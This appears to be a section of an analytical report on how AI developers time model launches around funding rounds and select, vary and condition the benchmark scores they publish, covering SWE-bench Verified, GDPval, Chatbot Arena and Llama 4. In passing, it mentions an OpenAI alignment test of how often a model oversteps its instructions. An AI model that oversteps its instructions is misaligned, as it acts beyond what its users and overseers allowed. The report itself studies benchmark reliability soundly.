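A researcher would need to know when investors signed to tell whether the launch date or the funding date moved. Private companies seldom publish this. Shroff and colleagues had an easier task because they studied public offerings, whose filing dates are on record. Baack and colleagues' published data could supply the 2025 launches for a larger test across 11 developers, but someone would still have to compile a matching list of funding dates.

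### Whether launches raised the price

A launch can raise the price of a round only if it comes before the company and its investors agree on that price. For three of the rounds above, the press reported a valuation before the launch that can be compared with the final one. The final valuations include the new money, so the comparison has to leave it out.

| Round | Valuation in early reports | Launch in between | Final valuation without the new money |
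|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $150 billion (early September) | o1-preview | $150.4 billion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $350 billion (early January) | Claude Opus 4.6 | $350 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | up to $950 billion, with up to $50 billion of new money (12 May) | Claude Opus 4.8 | $900 billion |

OpenAI's final valuation of $157 billion included $6.6 billion of new cash. If the $150 billion expected in September excluded that cash, the price did not rise after o1-preview appeared, although Shacknews treated the final figure as an improvement. The same is true of Anthropic's May round if the $950 billion that Sneos relayed from the New York Times included the new money. Early reports often do not specify whether a valuation includes new money, so this comparison is approximate. It suggests that investors had settled on a price before all three launches, either because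 the launches did not matter to them or because the company had already told them what was coming.

A launch might also persuade investors to put in more money at the same price. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was thought to have sought $2 billion in early 2025, but it raised $3.5 billion. In May 2026, after reports of a round of $30 billion to $50 billion, it received $50 billion in new commitments.

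Opus 4.8 was also an odd model to launch if Anthropic wanted to impress investors. In the launch post, published on the day of its largest private round, the company called the model "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor". Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, praised the company for its frankness. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists the model as fourth of the 189 that the research group was tracking at the time. Twelve days later, after announcing the round, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had made generally available. If it had wanted a launch to help it raise money, it could have tried to release Fable 5 first.

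Still, investors could have heard about Fable 5 before its release. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in the Opus 4.8 announcement to bring Mythos-class models to all customers in the coming weeks. Selected organizations had been using Mythos Preview since April, about a month before the press reported early talks about the round on 12 May. If any Claude model affected the price of that round, it was probably Mythos Preview.

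A launch more plausibly raised the price in OpenAI's autumn 2026 round. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Less than two weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* and others reported early talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, an increase of about 40%.

A launch can raise a company's valuation without exaggeration or special timing, because a better model makes the company worth more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs its own tests, found Astra more efficient than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Investors who raised their offers after reading this were responding to an independent result.

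Anthropic's growth is another ordinary explanation for why launches and funding rounds cluster. Its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May, while its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. Investors were therefore paying about 27 times revenue in February and at most 21 times in May. If hype about Mythos had driven the price, that multiple should have gone up. Strong models bring in customers and revenue, and a company with fast-growing revenue can raise money on good terms soon after a launch. Launches and rounds would therefore cluster even if nobody coordinated their timing.

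### Rivals, conferences and competitions

The Next Web reported that OpenAI launched Astra two days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, and that the Financial Times described OpenAI's launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead. OpenAI could not have built a model in two days, but it could have brought forward the launch of one that was nearly ready.

This pair could also be a coincidence, so it needs the same test as the funding dates. The leading models in Epoch AI's *Models* database of releases include OpenAI models released on 5 March, 23 April, 9 July and 3 September 2026. They came 28, 7, 30 and 2 days after the latest Claude Opus or Fable launch, an average of 17 days. Anthropic's funding events followed its launches by an average of 16 days. In this very small sample, OpenAI's launches followed Anthropic's about as closely as Anthropic's funding events did. Anyone who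 takes the funding gaps as a sign that investors set the timetable would also have to take the OpenAI gaps as a sign that rivals do.

Events outside a developer's control also determine some launch dates. Google held its annual developer conference on 19 and 20 May 2026, and a leak the week before had led observers to expect a new video model there, according to Sneos. Several companies can end up making announcements in the same week as such an event, since rivals do not want Google to get all the press coverage. These dates can also fall near a funding round by coincidence.

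The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, provided a date of this kind in July 2025, and a dispute over timing followed. On 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems. Three former medalists recruited by OpenAI had given its answers 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with grades from the Olympiad's coordinators. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had waited because the organizers had asked AI companies to let the students have their recognition first. OpenAI's researchers replied that an organizer had asked them to wait only until after the closing ceremony, and that they had done so.

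OpenAI was also raising money that summer. On 1 August, 13 days after Wei's post, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had secured another $8.3 billion. The money was part of a $40 billion round that OpenAI had announced in March at a valuation of $300 billion. The result could not have raised that valuation, although it could have made investors keener to take part or helped with later share sales. A simple count of announcements made shortly before funding events would still include this one.

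A week's delay would have done OpenAI little harm with investors, since the news would still have come out before 1 August. But it would have let Google DeepMind announce a gold-medal score first, with official grades that OpenAI did not have. Competition with Google therefore explains OpenAI's choice of 19 July much better than its need for money does.

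## Choosing which benchmarks to publish

Developers choose which scores to publish as well as when to launch, and their choice of scores can mislead readers even if every score is correct. Suppose two equally good models are run on the same 20 tests, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each. Each model will score higher on about ten. If each developer publishes only the tests on which its own model scored higher, both launch posts will show a model that beats its rival every time, and the two posts will have no tests in common.

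Readers usually cannot find out which other tests a developer ran. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, on GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test. The public record does not show whether the developers skipped the test or ran it and withheld the result. In Dye's model, this uncertainty allows a company to hide a bad result.

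### The tests developers printed in 2025

Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks 11 leading developers published in 2025. Seven of the developers are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers went through the launch announcements for 139 model releases and copied out every benchmark by hand. They found at least one benchmark for 112 of the releases. After merging different names for the same test, they had 231 benchmarks.

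Most of these benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in only 46.8% of the launch posts. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Two launch posts picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468²), the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time, and the fifteenth about 3%.

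Such variety makes omissions hard to notice, even when a developer prints a test once and drops it because its next model does worse.

Developers also labelled the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the launch posts that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba's labels included "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across all the benchmarks. A broad label can make a narrow result look more important. A good LiveCodeBench score shows that a model can solve programming problems, but listing it under "reasoning" makes it seem to show a much broader ability. Readers who compare two developers' reasoning scores may also be comparing a programming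 test with a physics test.

Developers continued to publish scores on a test with known faults. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's appearances in 2025 launch posts came after FutureHouse published this estimate.

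Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in launch posts are marketing tools as much as scientific ones. Their counts show that launch posts are a poor basis for comparing models. They don't show that developers hid bad results, because the dataset contains only published results. The choice of benchmarks also varies partly for legitimate reasons. The dataset includes models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics test would make no sense, and developers need new tests when old ones become too easy.

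The study also covers only one year, so it cannot show a trend, and only launch posts, so a score that appeared only in a system card counts as missing. One researcher sorted the benchmarks by the skill they test, and the co-authors reviewed the results. Any sorting mistakes would not affect the 63.2% and 38.5% figures, which are simple counts. The dataset contains no financial information. Adding funding dates could show whether launch posts published shortly before a funding round rely more on tests that appear only once.

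### How accurate the printed scores are

Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond to check whether the scores developers publish are correct. The test has 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, written so that experts can answer them but other people cannot easily find the answers online. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best model it had tested and compared its own score with the developer's published score. It treated its own score as the true one and calculated how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one (the p-value). For GPT-5, the gap was 1.2 points and Epoch's standard error was 2.2 points, so chance would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time.

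| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
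| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. However, eight separate tests can miss a small bias that all the developers share. The average gap, a more sensitive measure, is +0.66 points, with a standard error of 0.96 (the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by eight). The 95% range is −1.2 to +2.5 points. This calculation would have detected an average inflation of five points, but it could easily miss one or two points.

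The Mistral figure does not belong in this average, because Mistral did not publish a GPQA score for that model. Epoch instead used a result from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without that figure, the average gap rises to +1.14 points, with a standard error of 1.02 and a range from −0.9 to +3.1. Six of the seven remaining gaps favour the developer. If gaps in either direction were equally likely, at least six of seven would favour the developer about 6% of the time.

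These calculations probably overstate the role of chance. Epoch's standard error for DeepSeek R1 matches the result of treating the 198 questions as a random sample of all such questions: √(0.717 × 0.283 / 198) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the gap between them about the same. An average gap of one point is therefore less likely to be due to chance than the standard error suggests. It may still have an innocent cause, such as a difference in prompts, and Epoch acknowledges that its comparison would not reveal a bias in its own method.

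Epoch's finding is less reassuring about tests that only the developer can run. A developer could also pass Epoch's check while leaving out every test on which its model did badly. Mistral, the only developer in the table without a published score, also had the weakest model, which scored 15.7 points below the next weakest on Epoch's own tests. But this is only one case, and the model dates from July 2024, when scores were generally lower.

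### GPT-6 Astra and the missing GDPval score

OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains 40 rows of results, 27 of which include at least one rival's model. Astra leads in 21 of those 27, ties in one and trails in five. OpenAI changed several scores after publication (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*), so earlier copies may give a slightly different count. Six rows cover alignment, including how often the model oversteps its instructions, whereas Baack and colleagues had found no safety tests in the launch posts of 2025.

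OpenAI's post includes some unflattering results. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But OpenAI was much more selective in the opening, where it called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cited three benchmarks on which Astra scored 98%, 99.9% and 100%. Much further down, a table gives results from the Intelligence Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. Astra ranks fourth of six models on that index and third of five on the firm's index of coding agents.

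None of the 40 rows is for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. OpenAI introduced it in September 2025 as an early attempt to measure how close its models were to outperforming people at economically valuable work, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Professionals write the tasks, which come from 44 occupations, and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI featured the test prominently when it launched GPT-5.2, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 84.9%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Daily AI Bites' *GPT-5.5*.

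TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out the omission of GDPval a day after the launch. It found the choice odd because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just suggested that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI defines that term by performance at economically valuable work. The newsletter Tech Trenches reported that GDPval was also missing from the system card. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which runs to 29 September, does not mention GDPval.

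OpenAI built the test and had published scores for several earlier models, so readers had good reason to think it had also run the test on Astra. In Dye's model, they should then treat the missing score as a sign of a poor result.

OpenAI may also have left the test out because it had become too easy to show much progress. GPT-5.5 had scored only 1.9 points higher on it than its predecessor. The launch post instead included AutomationBench, another test of professional tasks, on which Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. But this doesn't fully explain the omission, because OpenAI still published results for GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, on which Sol had already scored 94.6% and 97.5%.

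Another possible reason is that human grading takes time and money, and OpenAI may not have finished it by the launch date. The omission may not be specific to Astra. OpenAI's June preview of GPT-5.6 had no GDPval table, according to the software vendor Tosea, though that preview covered only coding, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing Astra's score or by saying that it no longer uses the test.

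No published source links the missing score to OpenAI's funding talks that month, and hiding a poor result would also have helped sales. Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of the launch, mentioned the omission alongside OpenAI's funding round and IPO filing but declined to infer a motive from the dates.

### Eighteen months of SWE-bench Verified

Developers can also print accurate scores on a test that no longer measures what readers think it does. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, in August 2024 and announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. In those 18 months the benchmark became a fixture of launch posts, sales presentations and executive briefings, according to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. It ranked seventh in popularity in the 2025 data of Baack and colleagues, and fourth among closed models.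 (They mistakenly count it among the benchmarks published in 2025.)

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the test. The first is that many of its tasks were faulty. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the automatic check accepted only repairs that used a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention. In another, the description covered one fault but the check required repairs to three.

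If those 82 tasks are impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model that has never seen the answers can score at most 83.6% (418 out of 500). The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so the leading models had very little room to show a real difference.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the answers during training. The tasks come from public software projects, and AI developers commonly train models on code from such projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the check required a setting that the description left out, but GPT-5.2 named that setting in its written reasoning.

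Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score. The best score had risen 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI did not show that memory explains all 31 successes, but an effect of that size could explain much of what launch posts had presented as progress.

Dropping a test can be as convenient for a developer as keeping it, for example when a rival has taken the lead. OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified seem sound. It published examples that others can check, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI cast doubt on its own earlier scores only weeks before it closed a $122 billion round, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress investors. But this did OpenAI little harm, because its rivals' scores became equally doubtful. The announcement also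 gave every developer a respectable reason to leave the test out, so readers could no longer treat a missing score as a sign of a poor result.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to Ganhotra, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI found that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. That April, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published SWE-bench Pro scores with notes about possible memorization. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores in old launch posts with the tasks it judged faulty removed.

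## Testing many versions and publishing the best score

A developer can also keep the test fixed and vary the model. Before a launch, it usually has several variants of the same model, each tuned differently. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even if the test is sound and every measurement is made honestly. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models. The research group LMSYS launched it in May 2023. The site later became LMArena, has since raised venture capital, and is now called Arena.

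### How the Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to the site types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the first model, the second, a tie, or "both are bad." The site picks the pair and reveals the names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), so voters cannot favor a famous name. But a vote records only which answer the visitor liked, and they may like an answer for its friendly tone rather than its correctness.

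Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that game and sports organizers also use to rank players. Each AI model has a rating R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has 1417 points and B has 1317, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, A wins 1/1.562, or 64%, of their contests. A would win 51.4% with a 10-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the rating software, which computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It can therefore compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as they faced some of the same opponents.

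These ratings have a margin of error because the voters are a sample. A model that receives n votes against equally strong opponents wins about half of them, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near an even contest, each percentage point of wins is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√n. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

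Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Each has a 16% chance of scoring at least one standard error too high, but the chance that at least one of them does is 82% (1 − 0.84^10). By picking the highest score, the developer selects the variant whose voters happened to favor it most. With N equally good variants, the highest score is too high on average by the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one standard error.

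| Equally good variants tested | Expected error of the best score, in standard errors | In rating points, 1,000 votes each | In rating points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

An extra 13 points raises a model's apparent chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to about 52%. Customers would be unlikely to notice this difference, but it can move a model up several places where many models have similar ratings.

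A leaderboard can produce the same error even when nobody hides any results, because its top entry is the highest of many uncertain scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models on each sample, and checking how far each winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. On SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the researchers estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. Seven of the 13 rises in the leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points, so many announcements of a new record there may have reflected only luck.

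Hidden variants add to this error, but on a benchmark with fixed questions they add less than their number suggests. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so the errors in their scores are correlated. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants increase the lead needed to be statistically convincing only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. On the Arena, each variant gets different questions from different voters, so the figures in the table should be more accurate there.

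### Luck, better variants and unreleased ones

Variants usually differ in quality, and testing them is a sensible way to find the best. The highest score reflects both quality and luck, and the share due to each depends on how much the variants differ. The next table splits the winner's lead over the average variant into these two parts, assuming 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true ratings | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
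|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

If voters like some variants much more than others, publishing the best score gains the developer many points, and that score is still nearly right. New votes after release will remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from voters' real preference. Even a real preference may have little to do with how well the variant writes software or handles a legal question.

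All of this assumes the developer releases the variant it tested. If it publishes one variant's score and releases another, customers also miss out on the 38 points of real quality in the last row. Collecting more votes on the tested variant would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise score for a model that customers don't get.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues (2025) examined how much private testing took place on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combining several sources that together covered two million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that had an interest in the outcome because its own models were on the leaderboard. Through Cohere, the group also had data that outsiders could not get, including the questions Arena visitors had put to Cohere's models.

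The public data left out votes on unreleased models, so the group had to find those models itself. Between January and March 2025, it used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site and ask the anonymous models who they were. It attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta.

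A model's description of itself is imperfect evidence of who made it, since other companies build models on Llama and those may also identify as Llama in their output. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta are based on four or fewer answers. Even without those seven, Meta would have had 20 variants on the main leaderboard, twice as many as Google.

The group then tested how much a developer could gain by submitting several variants. It entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the site that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is about 1.1 times its standard error and could easily arise by chance, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about 2.2 times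 its standard error, which makes a real difference between the variants more likely.

Every battle in the Arena sends a visitor's question to two models, and developers can use those questions to learn what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%.

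To measure the effect of such data, the group trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. It tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of human voters. The version without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time. The win rate was 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%, more than double the first version's rate. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data had not improved the model's general knowledge.

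### LMArena's reply

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and several of its objections hold up. The strongest concerned a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, pointed out that the size of this gain depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. LMArena estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. The text of the study now gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still has 100 points for ten.

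A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points (50/1.87). With 3,000 votes each, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and real differences between the variants for the other 47. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether choosing a better variant distorts the leaderboard, and less about the numbers. The technical note calls choosing a better variant "part of a benchmark's job", and The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted LMArena as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people. That is a fair defense of testing many variants and releasing the best one, but it does not answer the complaint that a developer with 27 attempts has an advantage over a rival that made one, even if the rival's models are better on average.

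LMArena also argued that the effect of luck quickly goes to zero because new votes keep arriving. The effect does fade in the long run, but "quickly" is too strong if the site pools old and new votes. A score that is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points too high after another 2,000, and it would take 27,000 new votes to bring the error down to about 1 point. Readers of a launch post see the score on the first day, when the error is largest.

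LMArena correctly noted that the 112% figure came from a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, not from the live site, and the study's abstract now says that the gain was on ArenaHard. The experiment still suggests that training on Arena questions would help on the live site, but it doesn't show by how much. LMArena was also right that the two copies of Aya Vision 8B had overlapping margins of error. This doesn't weaken the study's argument, because a developer that publishes the best of several scores is taking advantage of that kind of random variation.

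Another disagreement was over which models count as open. The study put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, and LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose license restricts how people use them. The higher figure is the relevant one for judging whether the leaderboard favors closed models.

The company's denial that it favored large developers is only partly convincing. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. (The study found only six of Cohere's, though over a slightly shorter period, so it may also have undercounted other developers' variants.) But in the same reply, the company promised that a future policy would "explicitly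 state" that every developer may test several variants, so developers who had read the old policy might not have known this. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

The practice continues under clearer rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows a developer to test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Once the site starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. If a model was first tested anonymously, its score stays "preliminary" until it receives enough votes after its release. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules. Neither version requires a developer to disclose how many variants it tried, although Singh and colleagues had recommended both disclosure and a cap on the number.

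Readers therefore know that hidden results probably exist, but not how many there are. About two years after the site's launch, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models. In Dye's model, investors can discount for hidden results if they know how likely such results are. But an average of about three private tests for every four public models is a poor guide to any one developer's hidden results when one developer runs 27 private tests and another runs none.

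### Llama 4

Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025, releasing two models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download and previewing a larger one, Behemoth. In its announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta said that Maverick gave more performance for its cost than any other model in its class, and in the same sentence cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That version, which was different from the Maverick people could download, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

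Meta's announcement did disclose that the score of 1417 came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. But the same sentence used the score to support a claim about Maverick's value for money, even though Meta had not released that version. Readers had to notice that phrase to realize that the score did not apply to the product. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the score as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation.

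In a statement that Willison (2025) posted on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable Maverick to its site and promised to tighten its rules. By 11 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a user post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

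Luck cannot explain Maverick's fall from second to 32nd place. Meta had built a variant that was very good at winning votes and then released one that was much worse at it. In the Cohere experiments, neighboring models were 3 to 4 points apart. If the models above the downloadable Maverick were packed as tightly, 30 places would span roughly 100 to 115 points. Luck would add only about 13 points to the best of 27 equally good variants. An example ranking that LMArena published with its rating code also suggests that voters preferred the experimental version. It still places experimental Maverick between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it includes models released as late as May 2025.

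Meta told reporters that the ranked model was a chat-optimized version and that it experimented with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The headline is harsher than the findings, because the article notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had correctly labeled this one "Experimental". A Meta executive also denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher scores, Neowin reported. That denial does not settle the Arena question, because nobody disputes that Meta advertised one version's score and released another version.

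Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later made a stronger accusation. *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reports that by November 2025 he had told colleagues he planned to leave and start his own company. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, LeCun admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

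When a developer uses different models for different benchmarks, the results table can show a combination of scores that no single model achieved, even though each score is a true measurement of one of them. Suppose one variant scores 80 in conversation and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 80. Each variant averages 70, but a table that takes the better result on each benchmark shows a single model with 80 in both.

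LeCun was senior enough to know what had happened, but he was also leaving to start his own business. The public record confirms his account for the Arena, but there is much less public evidence about other tests. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Epoch AI's score for Maverick was 2.8 points below Meta's, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### A company that did not need investors

Meta paid for Llama 4 out of its advertising profits and had no funding round to close in April 2025. Its shares had been publicly traded for more than a decade, and it was buying some of them back at the time, so a higher share price made those purchases more expensive. The Llama 4 case is therefore strong evidence that a developer can present results misleadingly without needing to raise money.

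Meta still had an interest in how investors saw it. It pays many employees partly in shares, and shareholders who doubt its spending on AI can sell. But the same is true of almost every listed technology company at any time, so this interest cannot explain why Meta promoted that score in that week. Other motives explain it at least as well. Meta wants outside programmers to build on Llama rather than on other free models, and a high place on a popular leaderboard attracts them. The Llama team also depended on Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for its computing budget, much as a start-up depends on its investors. If the team exaggerated to impress management, it misjudged the risk, since The Decoder reported that LeCun described Zuckerberg as furious after the launch.

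Singh and colleagues attributed more private variants to companies that could fund AI from their other businesses than to companies that relied on investors. This rough comparison suggests that the need for investors' money was not the main reason for testing many variants. On the two leaderboards together, the five companies with other businesses had 63 variants: 43 from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, 2 from Nvidia and 1 from Alibaba. The five that relied on investors had only 12, six of them Cohere's, including some that Cohere had submitted for the study. OpenAI had three and Anthropic none, although both announced funding rounds that March.

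The comparison covers only three months, and the script could not identify the makers of another 14 variants. Meta's total was unusually high because Llama 4 was about to launch, but even without Meta the self-funded companies lead by 20 to 12. They may lead only because large companies build more models and so have more variants to test. Fundraising could still cause some developers to test more variants than they otherwise would, but these counts give no sign of it. A better test would compare one developer's private testing before funding rounds with its testing at other times, over several years. Arena has the records to do this, but its public data leaves out the votes on unreleased models.

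## Choosing the conditions under which a model is tested

Meta's Arena score for Llama 4 came from a version that customers could not download. Even when a developer tests the model it sells, it can raise the score by changing how it runs the test. It chooses the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts at each question, any limits on time or steps, and who or what grades the answers. None of these choices is improper in itself, but scores obtained under different conditions can look comparable when they are not.

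### How much the harness matters

A harness for software tasks supplies the model's tools and prompts, shortens the record of its work when that record grows too long, and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a new harness changed a model's score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. By comparison, the scores of six leading models tested in the standard harness spanned only 4.9 points. xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in an outside harness and 72% to 75% in xAI's own. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models.

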